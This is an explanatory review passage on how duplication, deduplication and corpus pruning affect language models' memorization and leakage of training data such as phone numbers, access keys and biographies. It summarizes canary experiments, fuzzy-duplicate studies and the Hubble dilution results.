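Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how the number of times a string appears in the training data affects how often a model generates it. They used three models of 117 million, 345 million and 1.5 billion parameters trained on OpenWebText, a 39-gigabyte web corpus, and two of the C4 models trained by Lee and colleagues. They used a suffix array to count how often each 100-character string occurred in the training data, then generated text without prompts and counted how often each string reappeared. They scaled the counts from the generated text to match the size of the training set.

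A model that reproduced its training data in the original proportions would write a string with ten copies ten times as often as a string with one copy. The real models wrote it about 1,000 times as often. If the rate grows as a power of the copy count, the power must be 3, since 10³ = 1,000. Suppose a ten-copy string turns up 1,000 times in some large body of output. The cubic curve then predicts:

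| Copies left in the corpus | Share of copies deleted | Expected regenerations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 50% | 5³ = 125 |
| 2 | 80% | 2³ = 8 |
| 1 | 90% | 1³ = 1 |

On this curve, deleting half the copies removes 87.5 percent of the regenerations. A program that misses one duplicate, leaving two copies instead of one, still removes 99.2 percent. Even careless deduplication would therefore prevent most regenerations of text with many copies.

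By the same curve, adding copies increases extraction. After deduplicating, FineWeb2 deliberately repeats some documents, taking into account how often they were originally duplicated. A model would reproduce a string with seven copies, as in Olmo 3's most repeated web text, 7³ = 343 times as often as a string with one. No experiment has confirmed that the cubic curve holds at that scale. The OpenWebText and C4 models are small by present standards, and C4 contains roughly 175 billion tokens, compared with 4.5 trillion in the web part of Olmo 3's mix.

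Extra epochs had a weaker effect than extra copies. Doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled the regeneration rate at every copy count, while the cubic curve predicts that doubling the copies would raise it eightfold. Both changes double how many times the model trains on the string, but extra epochs also repeat the rest of the data, so the string's relative frequency stays the same.

Part of the steepness may come from the kind of text that people duplicate. A licence or template is easier to predict than a diary entry, so a model would reproduce it more readily even if both had the same number of copies. Carlini, Lee and colleagues found an example in T5, a family of models trained on C4 to fill in missing words. T5 memorized strings with 138 to 158 copies more often than strings with 159 to 196 copies, and most strings in the first group were mainly whitespace.

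The same team found a smoother curve for models trained on the Pile. They drew 1,000 strings from each of many narrow bands of copy counts, from 2 to about 900, and ran the prefix test on them. The share of strings extracted rose by a roughly constant amount each time the copy count doubled. GPT-Neo 2.7B, for example, completed 53.6 percent of strings with 100 copies when given 150 tokens of context. This result is compatible with the cubic curve because the two measure different things. Kandpal and colleagues counted how often a string appears in unprompted output, which can grow a thousandfold, while the share of strings a model completes when prompted cannot exceed 100 percent.

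### Recognizing copied text after deduplication

An attacker without the training data has to distinguish memorized strings from new text the model generated. Kandpal and colleagues tested three scores for this, each comparing the model's perplexity on a passage (how poorly it predicts the text) with another measure of how predictable the passage is. The other measure was the perplexity of a second model (GPT-2 small), the length of the passage after compression by an ordinary program, or the model's own perplexity on the passage in lower case.

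For strings with many copies, the best score reached an AUC of about 0.90. For strings with a single copy, all three scores were close to 0.5. When the attack wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 new passages, the score that used a second model found 60 percent of heavily duplicated strings and 10 percent of single-copy strings, while random guessing would find 0.1 percent. So an attacker who looks only at the most suspicious outputs does about 100 times better than guessing on single-copy strings, even though average accuracy on them is near chance.

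The team then generated a million samples each from the C4 model and the one trained after exact-substring removal. The original model produced 1,427,212 distinct 400-character strings from its training data, and the deduplicated model produced 68,090, about 21 times fewer. Lee and colleagues found a smaller drop with the same two models, but they measured the share of copied tokens rather than the number of distinct strings.

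Deduplication weakened two of the three scores used to recognize copied text. The AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 for the compression score and from 0.86 to 0.68 for the lower-case score, but only from 0.88 to 0.87 for the score that used a second model. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the few strings a deduplicated model still copies are unusual and therefore easier to recognize. They also point out that comparing two models resembles a test of counterfactual memorization, which deduplication does little to reduce.

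The attacker is still worse off after deduplication. The team measured these AUCs on samples that were half copied and half new, but copied text is much rarer in the output of a deduplicated model. An attacker searching real output would have to sift through many more new passages for each copied one, so the same AUC would produce more false alarms per success. A person whose record the attacker does find loses just as much privacy.

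### Experiments that control the number of copies

Researchers can separate the effect of duplication from the effect of the kind of text by planting strings, called canaries, in the training data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) used 800 email addresses and phone numbers as canaries, each with the text that came before it. The researchers put each canary into a fine-tuning set 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times, alongside 75,000 ordinary examples. They trained four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters for three epochs with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They then gave each model the preceding text and counted a success if the correct address or number appeared in its answer. The table shows the average share extracted over three training runs.

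| Model | 1 copy | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

All four curves start near zero and then rise steeply, but at very different numbers of copies. With ten copies, an attacker could recover most of the planted data from two of the models and almost none from the other two. There is thus no single number of copies below which a secret is safe. Cutting a string from 50 copies to 10 would nearly eliminate extraction from Gemma-3-1B but barely reduce it from Gemma-2-2B, where the string would have to be cut to one or two copies.

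The single-copy column fits the claim in *Position* that text appearing fewer than four times in training poses little risk, since a single-copy canary appears three times over three epochs. The exception is Gemma-2-2B, which leaked 0.8 percent of its single-copy canaries, or one or two of the 200.

Noor and colleagues planted different canaries at each duplication level, so some groups could have been harder to extract than others. To check, they trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 canaries at five duplication levels. Extraction rose from 0 percent at one copy to 36 percent at five, 90 percent at ten and 98 percent at 50. This is the most direct evidence that duplication itself causes the increase.

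The study also tested limiting the influence of each training example instead of the number of copies. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of the weight update that any one example can cause, had mixed effects. At ten copies it cut the extraction rate for LLaMA-3.2-1B from 64.4 to 2.2 percent, but at 50 copies it raised the rate for Gemma-3-1B from 61.7 to 83.3 percent. Differentially private training, which adds random noise on top of the cap, prevented extraction in all 9,600 tests, even those with 50 copies, though its formal guarantee covers the effect of a single example and so weakens when the same secret occurs in 50 of them.

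However, on a test with three possible answers, LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy fell from 79 to 47 percent, and VaultGemma-1B's fell from 54 to 32 percent, which is no better than guessing. Some of the protection may come from the models learning less. The results for Gemma-2-2B are more favorable to the method, since its accuracy fell only from 87 to 74 percent.

VaultGemma-1B's developers pretrained it with differential privacy, which protects its pretraining data but not data from later training. When the team fine-tuned it without added noise, it still leaked nearly half of the canaries that had 50 copies.

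These copy counts do not carry over directly to pretraining. A canary with 50 copies made up about one in 1,700 of the fine-tuning examples. It would need nearly six million copies to be as common among the 9.7 billion documents in Olmo 3's cleaned web pool. The fine-tuning study is good evidence for the shape of the curve, but only pretraining experiments can show how many copies it takes for a pretrained model to begin to leak.

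Newer pretraining evidence shows a gentler rise. For *Train Once, Answer All*, researchers planted canaries in the 210 billion tokens used to train a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. Raising the number of copies from 1 to 16 doubled the measured privacy risk for canaries made of rare tokens, the kind the model memorized most easily. A cubic curve would have predicted a 4,096-fold rise. But the canary test measures how easily an auditor can detect a string, which can change much less than how often the model writes it. The researchers also planted answers to benchmark questions in the same training data. Four copies raised the model's scores by about one percentage point and 144 copies by 19, so the effect grew more slowly than the number of copies.

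Copy count also doesn't capture how a secret appears in the text. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI fine-tuned models on canaries presented in different ways. When the training input already contained the secret, a model could learn to repeat it from the input and still fail to recall it without that help, even after extensive repetition. When the model had to predict the secret from the surrounding text, later recall could become reliable. Changing when a canary appeared in training, or which other canaries accompanied it, also changed recall substantially, even with the same number of copies.

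The models in Noor and colleagues' study had to predict each address or number from the text before it. This arrangement favours recall, so their extraction rates may be high for a given number of copies. In pretraining, a model has to predict a password the first time it occurs in a document, but it can copy later occurrences from the first. Ten copies on ten web pages are therefore probably more dangerous than ten copies on one page, even though a simple count is the same for both.

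## Memorized text that deduplication leaves in place

Deduplication software is worst at catching the more dangerous case, a secret that appears on ten different web pages. The software searches for long identical passages or whole documents that resemble each other, so it misses a short string repeated inside unrelated text. It also misses many longer passages that vary slightly from copy to copy, and most paraphrases.

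### Repeats that are too short to match

Suppose a programmer publishes a tutorial on adding a weather forecast to a website and accidentally leaves a working access key in the sample code. Forty bloggers adapt the tutorial. Each writes a new explanation and new code but copies the 30-token line that contains the 20-token key.

Deduplication leaves all forty copies of the key in the training data. A suffix-array program with a 50-token threshold deletes nothing because the posts share only 30 tokens in a row. A Bloom filter that checks runs of 13 tokens does detect the line, which contains 18 such runs. But the program deletes a paragraph only if repeats make up a large enough share of it, and the line accounts for less than 10 percent of the 188 runs in a 200-token paragraph. MinHash compares whole posts, and two 700-word posts with only one or two 5-grams in common have a similarity of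 about 0.001, so the chance of a match is practically zero.

A phone number is even shorter, and could appear on an employer's staff page, a sports club's site and a planning application that share no other text.

This example follows from how the programs work. No published study appears to have measured how many short secrets remain in several copies after a real pipeline. Leon found that most of the working secrets in Common Crawl appeared on more than one page, but those pages had not yet been deduplicated.

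Longer passages can survive too, when their copies are in different shards. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* gives a formula for how many. It assumes that each of a passage's c copies lands at random in one of N shards, and that the program keeps a copy only if no other copy is in the same shard. Each of the other c − 1 copies lands in a different shard with probability 1 − 1/N, so the expected share of copies kept is

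(1 − 1/N)ᶜ⁻¹

With 100 shards, the formula gives:

| Copies in the corpus | Share kept | Expected copies left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 91% | 9.1 |
| 50 | 61% | 31 |
| 100 | 37% | 37 |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 0.04 |

Suppose a corpus is split at random into 100 shards and a program deduplicates each shard separately. If the program deletes every copy that has a match in the same shard, boilerplate with 1,000 copies disappears, while a passage with ten copies keeps about nine of them. If it instead keeps one copy per shard, about 100 of the 1,000 remain. Real corpora are rarely split at random, so these numbers are only a guide.

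### Near-copies and mosaic memory

A fuzzy duplicate is a passage that matches another except for some changed tokens. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) tested whether fuzzy duplicates strengthen a model's memory of the original. The team was studying copyright traps, which are unique invented passages that a publisher hides many times in its web pages so that a membership inference attack can later detect whether a model was trained on them. Deduplication would delete identical traps, so the team tried varying them.

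The researchers generated 100 traps of 100 tokens each. They hid each trap in its own public-domain book, along with nine variants that had some tokens replaced by plausible alternatives. They then fine-tuned CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on the 100 books for one epoch and ran an attack to tell the original traps from 100 similar passages the model had never seen.

The attack had an AUC of 0.90 when the training data contained ten exact copies of a passage, and 0.59 when it contained one. When nine of the ten copies each had four changed tokens, the AUC was 0.87. With 32 changed tokens it was 0.68, so copies with a third of their tokens changed still helped the model memorize the passage. The researchers call this mosaic memory, because the model seems to piece the passage together from overlapping fragments.

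They also measured the longest run of tokens shared by any two versions of a trap, which determines whether a 50-token deduplication rule would catch them. The table gives averages for randomly placed and evenly spaced changes.

| Tokens changed out of 100 | Longest shared run (random) | AUC (random) | Longest shared run (even) | AUC (even) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 0.89 | 91 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.89 | 73 | 0.89 |
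| 4 | 61 | 0.87 | 41 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 42 | 0.84 | 22 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 26 | 0.78 | 11 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 14 | 0.68 | 6 | 0.65 |

Four evenly spaced changes, or eight at random positions, are enough for the average trap to remain after deduplication with a 50-token threshold. These changes only slightly weaken the model's memory of the original.

An AUC is hard to translate into a number of copies. In the published version of the work, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, therefore calculated how much of an exact copy each fuzzy duplicate is worth:

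(v − 1) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of versions planted, again ten, and v is the number of exact copies that would produce the same AUC. The formula subtracts 1 from each because one of the ten versions is always the original. In one run, versions with ten changed tokens gave the same AUC as 6.36 exact copies, so each altered version was equivalent to 5.36 / 9, or about 0.60, of an exact copy.

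In GPT-Neo 1.3B, averaged over five runs, a fuzzy duplicate with five changed tokens contributed about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. The figure fell to 0.65 with ten changed tokens, 0.45 with twenty and 0.19 with fifty. Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B gave similar results. Inserting a random token after every twenty tokens reduced the figure only to 0.83, while reversing the order of one in ten pairs of tokens reduced it to 0.53.

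For sensitive content, the effect depends on which tokens differ between copies. If forty websites reprint a court report with different cuts and spellings, every version contains the defendant's name and the charge, so each one reinforces the model's memorization of them. On the 500 staff pages built from one template, the names and phone numbers differ, so a model trained on all the pages would learn the template well but train on each number only once. Shilov and colleagues scored whole passages, so they did not measure how well a model recalls the tokens that differ.

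The team also tested extraction by prompting the models with the first 50 tokens of each original passage. Even after ten exact copies, GPT-Neo 1.3B completed only 4 of the 100 passages word for word, and GPT-Neo 2.7B completed 5. The researchers therefore measured partial matches with BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. For the 1.3B model, the average score was 0.175 with ten exact copies, 0.108 when nine of the ten copies each had ten tokens changed, and 0.062 with a single copy.

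In Shilov and colleagues' results, fuzzy duplicates appear to contribute less to extraction than to membership inference, although the paper concludes that the two effects are about equal. Copies with ten changed tokens produced about 40 percent of the gain in BLEU (extraction) that exact copies did, compared with 88 percent of the gain in AUC (membership inference). Copies with fifty changed tokens added nothing to BLEU. This comparison is rough because the scores vary a great deal between passages.

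### How common near-copies are

Shilov and colleagues (2024) searched the Pile for fuzzy duplicates of 2,000 sampled passages, each 100 tokens long and occurring between 32 and about 1,000 times. Nearly 15 percent had at least one fuzzy duplicate with a single changed token, and almost 30 percent had at least one with up to four changed tokens. For one passage in ten, fuzzy duplicates outnumbered exact copies. These are minimum figures, because the team searched only the roughly 80 percent of the Pile without copyright problems and counted only fuzzy duplicates that themselves occurred at least twice.

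This finding complicates the copy-count curves that Carlini, Lee and colleagues and Kandpal and colleagues measured on natural text. A string they counted as having 32 copies could also have had more than 32 fuzzy duplicates, so their curves may attribute memorization to exact copies when near-copies caused it. Experiments with planted strings, like those of Noor and colleagues, avoid this problem.

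In their 2026 paper, Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus whose developers had already removed documents with a similarity above 0.8. This deleted half of the bytes, but more than 50 million 100-token passages still occurred at least 100 times each. The team took 100 passages with about 1,000 exact copies each and searched 5 percent of the corpus to estimate how many near-copies the whole corpus contained. The average passage had about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits (insertions, deletions or replacements of a single token) and more than 20,000 within 50 edits. Deleting every near-copy that shared a 50-token run with the original would still have left about 2,500 within 20 edits.

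The examples include Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow one template, and slightly different copies of software licences. The team chose these passages because they were already heavily repeated, and does not expect randomly chosen passages to have many fuzzy duplicates. The counts are good evidence that boilerplate survives deduplication, but little evidence of whether a medical record on three websites would.

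Chat logs may be a more worrying source of sensitive near-copies. Ntumba's (2026) article for Imperial College London about the research, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, gives the example of someone who returns to a chatbot every month to update the same tax documents. If the developer trains on those conversations, the training data may contain versions that differ by only a few numbers. Ntumba also writes that reworded text can contribute nearly as much to memorization as exact copies, but the researchers' own tests of rewording gave much lower figures.

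### Text that repeats a meaning

*SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) defines semantic duplicates as items that are similar in meaning but not identical. It finds them with embeddings, lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to items so that those with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers disagree about whether semantic duplicates add to memorization.

Shilov and colleagues had three chatbots paraphrase each planted passage in nine ways and repeated their experiment on GPT-Neo 1.3B. For memorization, a paraphrase by Llama-3-8B was worth 0.13 of an exact copy, one by Mistral-7B 0.21 and one by GPT-4o 0.34. The chatbots whose paraphrases were worth more also kept more of the original wording. On average, a paraphrase shared about 8 four-token runs with the original for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 29 for GPT-4o. Copies with 15 of their 100 tokens replaced at random,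 which garbles the meaning, were worth 0.43, more than the paraphrases from any of the chatbots. The team concludes that memorization is mainly syntactic, meaning it depends much more on shared tokens than on shared meaning.

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*. They took 1,000 educational web pages and made altered versions of each by changing some characters, dropping some words, capitalizing every other letter, or translating the page into Chinese, French or German. For each version they computed the gradient, which gives the direction training on the text would push the model's weights. If two texts have nearly the same gradient, training on one is much like training on the other.

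In small models, the gradients of a page and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English pages, and they mostly reflected surface features such as language and capitalization. In more capable models, the gradients of a page and its altered versions were consistently more alike than those of unrelated pages. Within one family of models, this difference appeared after fewer training steps in the larger models. Kazdan and colleagues conclude that texts with the same meaning act more like exact copies as models improve.

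They express the consequence as an effective number of documents. If a model trains on n documents that cover K distinct meanings, and a is the share of the gradient that depends on meaning (after subtracting what all documents have in common), the training is worth about as much as

n / (1 + a(n − 1)/K)

independent documents. For a million documents covering 100,000 meanings, this is about 500,000 if a is 0.1 but only about 167,000 if a is 0.5. The same corpus is therefore more repetitive for a model that is better at recognizing meaning.

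### Whether scale or measurement explains the disagreement

Model size could explain part of the difference, but neither team tested this directly. Shilov and colleagues compared GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters and found that the relative value of fuzzy duplicates did not increase with size and was slightly higher in the smallest model. However, they made those duplicates by replacing tokens, and they tested paraphrases only on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They acknowledge that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning. Kazdan and colleagues lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognize semantic duplicates, so they used exact repeats as a stand-in and trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters. Repetition raised the loss of the larger models more, but these runs do not test the effect of paraphrases.

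The measures differ too, although they are related. A small training step on text B changes the loss on text A by approximately

−η · g(A) · g(B)

where g(A) and g(B) are the two gradients and η is the size of the step. If a translation's gradient points in a similar direction to the original's, training on the translation should lower the model's loss on the original, and an attack based on loss could detect some of that. So the gradient results do bear on memorization.

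These findings are weaker evidence than they may seem, for two reasons. First, Kazdan and colleagues mainly test whether versions of the same page are more alike than unrelated pages, which can be true even when the versions are only slightly alike. If unrelated pairs all had a similarity close to 0.01, pairs at 0.1 would stand out clearly, although an exact copy would score 1. Second, a model can have a lower average loss without having learned the wording. A French article about a dam can teach a model when the dam opened, which helps it predict an English article on the same subject, but the model still has to get every English word right to reproduce a passage.

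For verbatim memorization, the evidence therefore favours the mosaic finding, at least for models of up to a few billion parameters. To settle the question, researchers would have to plant passages and their paraphrases in the training data of both small and large models, then try to extract the originals. The closest existing work is a set of Hubble models that Wei and colleagues pretrained on paraphrased text.

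The dispute matters little for a random access key, which has no paraphrase. Personal facts are an intermediate case. Ten profiles may describe someone differently but give the same name and date of birth, so the sensitive tokens still repeat exactly. Meaning matters most for hazardous text, whose harm does not depend on exact wording.

Large corpora probably contain more semantic duplicates than small samples suggest. Kazdan and colleagues computed embeddings for about 190 million documents and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. Similarity grew steadily with sample size up to about a million documents, and much faster above ten million. In a corpus written by a language model, the faster growth began at about a tenth of that size.

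### What stricter matching would delete

A developer could catch more repeats by lowering the 50-token threshold. At 20 tokens, deduplication would catch the line with the access key in the weather example but still miss a phone number. Shilov and colleagues estimate that a 20-token threshold would remove the near-copies that add most to memorization but leave thousands of looser ones per passage. They also warn that it could delete valuable text and leave gaps in documents. Twenty tokens is only about 15 words, so it would also delete common legal phrases and short quotations.

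Searching directly for near-copies takes a lot of computation. The SlimPajama search checked 5 percent of the corpus for versions of only 300 passages, but it took 96 hours on 80 processors. A developer would need a much more efficient method to check every passage.

*Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* makes it easier to estimate how much text would be lost. After removing near-duplicate documents with MinHash, the Tencent researchers split the remaining text into sentences and counted how often each one occurred. Sentences that occurred once made up 42.9 percent of the text, those with two to four copies made up 23.9 percent, and those with more than 20 copies made up 16.7 percent. Keeping one copy of each sentence would therefore delete between 41 and 50 percent of the text.

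Much of that would be a loss. In the samples the team inspected, the most repeated passages were mainly templates, licences and advertisements, but passages with few copies included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposted articles. The team also reports that the developers of FineWeb, FineWeb2's predecessor, tried keeping only one copy of each line and got worse models than with MinHash alone.

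The Tencent method keeps more of a passage's copies if the passage is short or has few copies, and deletes more if it is long or very common. Models trained on the resulting data did best overall in the team's comparison. But this policy works against privacy, because a sentence that gives someone's address on three websites is both short and rare, so the program would tend to keep all three copies.

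The method could protect some personal data by accident. Before counting copies, the program replaces numbers in ordinary prose with a placeholder, so that templates differing only in dates or prices count as the same text. Sentences that invite readers to call different phone numbers would probably count as copies too. If there were thousands of them, the program would delete most, along with phone numbers that occurred only once. It doesn't replace numbers in code, so access keys there would not be protected this way.

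Deleting semantic duplicates seems to have less of a downside, since Abbas and colleagues report that it speeds up learning without hurting performance. But if memorization depends mainly on shared tokens rather than shared meaning, removing paraphrases would do little to prevent verbatim leaks. Shilov and colleagues suggest that stricter token matching might save more training compute than matching by meaning, though they did not test this.

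Developers also have a performance reason to remove the repeats that deduplication misses. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, note that even aggressively deduplicated corpora contain some repeats, and find that repetition systematically worsens a model's loss on new text, most of all at an intermediate number of repeats. But repeating well-chosen text can help. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that training for up to ten epochs on a heavily filtered dataset can beat one epoch on the full dataset, which was ten times larger. It also found that choosing how many copies of each document to include can improve a dataset further. A developer who repeats good documents would also repeat any phone numbers or passwords in them.

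## Why the same secret is memorized better in a smaller corpus

Deduplication and quality filters also make a corpus smaller, which by itself affects how well a model memorizes the remaining text. A phone number that occurs once both before and after pruning shares the pruned corpus with less other text. The Hubble project tested this effect by planting identical passages in a small corpus and a large one.

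### Identical passages in two corpora

Wei and colleagues trained eight models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English web text from DataComp-LM's filtered and deduplicated corpus. For each combination of model and corpus size, they trained one model on the ordinary text and one on the same text with planted passages. The smaller corpus was the first 100 billion tokens of the larger one after shuffling, so it was effectively a random fifth.

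The planted material included passages from books and recent Wikipedia articles, benchmark questions, court records, chat logs and invented biographies. The team randomly assigned each item between 0 and 256 copies, mostly at levels of 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. Items with zero copies serve as controls. To keep the counts accurate, the team deleted 7,540 web documents that matched planted text. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08 percent of the small corpus and 0.016 percent of the large one.

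Each biography follows a template that gives a person's nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and a random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits. The paper's abstract uses a password to illustrate the main result, but the team planted no passwords. The identifier is the closest substitute because it is as long and random as many access keys.

The team measured each model's loss on the planted text. They also tested whether the model could pick a missing detail from a list of candidates, usually ten, and whether it could write the detail itself. The prompt contained the biography up to the missing detail, the person's name and nationality, or only the name.

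On nearly every test, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized an item less well when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion, with the same number of copies in each corpus. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. In the smaller corpus, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks. With 16 copies, an attacker who already knew the rest of a biography could get the missing detail from the 8-billion-parameter model almost every time.

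Model size had the opposite effect. The table gives AUCs for a simple membership inference attack that used only loss to separate planted items from the zero-copy controls after training on 500 billion tokens.

| Planted text | Model | 1 copy | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 1B | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Biographies | 8B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
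| Passages from little-read books | 1B | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Passages from little-read books | 8B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The larger model reached any given AUC with fewer copies, so training a larger model on a pruned corpus increases the risk in two ways. Items with one copy were nearly undetectable in the large corpus, which is reassuring for secrets that appear only once, but the attack is weak and uses no reference models.

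### Which details leak

Memorization differed greatly between kinds of personal data, which the figures for whole biographies don't show. The models reproduced email addresses under every form of attack, even when given only the name. This may be partly because the address in the paper's example is the person's first name at a common mail provider. Occupations were the hardest to recover. Given only the name and nationality, the models picked the right occupation less than half the time, but picked most other details almost perfectly at high copy counts.

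The models could reproduce the random identifier when the prompt contained the full biography that preceded it, but when given only the name, they continued with a generic sentence. A tester who tried only the name would have concluded that the identifier was safe. An attacker trying to extract an access key would do much better if they knew the code or text that came before it.

Chat logs leaked less. The best result came from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the small corpus. Given a description of a person and ten usernames to choose from, it picked the right one 34 percent of the time for chats with 64 copies, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

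Wei and colleagues also pretrained two models, one of each size, on 100 billion tokens in which every copy of a biography or of a question from one benchmark was a different paraphrase. A program checked that each paraphrased biography still contained all the facts. When the prompt supplied every other fact, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the missing one 89 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the model trained on exact copies. When the prompt gave only the name, the model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies at high copy counts. The smaller model could pick out details but could not write them from a prompt. Neither model did better than chance on the original wording of the benchmark questions.

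Paraphrases helped the larger model memorize facts whose tokens recur in every version, such as a date of birth, which partly answers the question left open by the dispute over semantic duplicates. Ten differently worded profiles of one person can therefore act much like ten copies of that person's details, and deduplication software would keep all ten.

### What the comparison leaves open

Training took about 48,000 weight updates on the small corpus and 238,500 on the large one. An item with 16 copies came up about once every 3,000 updates in the shorter run and once every 15,000 in the longer one, which also had more time to overwrite it. The experiment cannot separate the effect of relative frequency from that of a longer run. This matters less to a developer who prunes a corpus and then trains for proportionally fewer steps, because relative frequency and run length change together.

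The team also applied no pruning rule. They planted the passages after DataComp-LM's filters had run and drew the smaller corpus at random, so every planted copy remained. Pruning by an efficiency score could keep more or fewer of a secret's copies than random sampling would.

Dilution also takes a lot of compute. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens took 7,620 GPU-hours, and training on five times as much text takes about five times as long. The larger run did produce a far better model, which scored 54 percent on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, compared with 28 percent for the smaller run. But developers prune to avoid the compute that the extra text requires.

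### How much pruning changes relative frequency

Pruning multiplies a string's relative frequency by s/r, where s is the share of its copies that survive and r is the share of the corpus that survives. Cutting a corpus from 500 to 100 billion tokens while keeping every copy of a secret makes the secret five times as frequent. If deduplication also reduces the secret from 16 copies to 1, its frequency is 5 × 1/16 = 5/16 of what it was before pruning.

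| Copies left of the original 16 | Relative frequency compared with before |
|---|---|
| 16 | 5 times |
| 8 | 2.5 times |
| 4 | 1.25 times |
| 3 | 0.94 times |
| 1 | 0.31 times |

Deduplication has to remove more than four in five copies to offset the smaller corpus, or more than 91 percent at the 9 percent retention of Beam's web pipeline. That is realistic for long passages with many copies. But deduplication misses the access key in forty differently worded blog posts, so the key's relative frequency would rise about elevenfold unless other filters removed most of the posts.

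If relative frequency alone determined memorization, an item with 4 copies in Hubble's small corpus would be memorized as well as one with 20 copies in the large corpus. The results support the prediction that an item needs fewer copies in the small corpus, but they do not establish the 4-to-20 ratio.

### Forgetting during training

Relative frequency cannot be the whole explanation, because Wei and colleagues got very different results without changing it. They trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, with the same number of copies of the same passages, but put the copies in only one half or one quarter of each run. When the passages were only in the first quarter, the model had not memorized them by the end. When they were only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than the one whose copies were spread over the whole run.

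Saved versions of the models show that memorization of passages with 256 copies rose while copies were still appearing in the training data, peaked after the last one, and then declined. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers should place sensitive data early in training. Developers who know which documents are sensitive could usually delete them instead, so the advice is most useful for whole sources that are risky but valuable, such as court records. Early placement protects only the finished model, since anyone with an early saved version could still extract the passages.

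Some strings resist forgetting better than others. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied strings that the Pythia models can complete word for word. They split the effect of a weight update on the loss for a string into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the loss) × (size of the update) × cos(angle)

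The cosine is positive if the update moves the weights in a direction that helps predict the string, and negative if it moves them the other way. For strings that occurred more than five times in the training data, updates from other text had a negative cosine from early in training, and it kept falling until training ended. Ordinary training was constantly overwriting these strings, so the model needed repeated copies to retain them. For memorized strings with five or fewer copies, the cosine stayed near zero, so other text hardly disturbed them.

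This suggests that dilution works best on secrets with many copies and less well on a rare string a model has already memorized. But the evidence for rare strings is thin. Eichin and colleagues used 32 strings per group, chosen because the finished model could complete them, so the sample leaves out rare strings that the model learned and then forgot. They also excluded code, where access keys are likely to be.

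Longer training also has an effect that works against dilution. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained models to memorize 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, some of which appeared far more often than others. The rarer sequences took longer to memorize but needed fewer presentations, because the models had become better at memorizing through practice. In the 12-layer models, a sequence that appeared a tenth as often needed only about a fifth as many presentations.

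The researchers then replaced all the sequences with new ones partway through training. The models learned the new set faster than the old one, and the largest one-layer model memorized some new sequences after a single presentation. By the end of training, that model had almost completely forgotten the old set.

Both results fit Hubble's timing runs, in which models retained late passages and forgot early ones. They also imply that a longer run has two opposing effects. It contains more text that can overwrite a secret, but the model memorizes more quickly late in the run. Overwriting evidently had the larger effect in Hubble, since models from the longer runs memorized less. Natural text differs from random bits, though, and Nguyen and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, while pretraining runs usually lower it towards the end.

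### Three ways to use the saved computation

After pruning a corpus, a developer can train for fewer steps, repeat the remaining text, or refill the corpus with new documents. Suppose a corpus of 500 billion tokens contains a million secrets, each appearing once. Pruning keeps a fifth of the text and, for simplicity, a random fifth of the secrets.

| After pruning, the developer | Tokens trained on | Different secrets | Times the model trains on each | Tokens per appearance of a secret |
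|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no pruning) | 500 billion | 1,000,000 | 1 | 500 billion |
| trains for fewer steps | 100 billion | 200,000 | 1 | 100 billion |
| repeats the kept text | 500 billion | 200,000 | 5 | 100 billion |
| refills with new documents | 500 billion | 1,000,000 | 1 | 500 billion |

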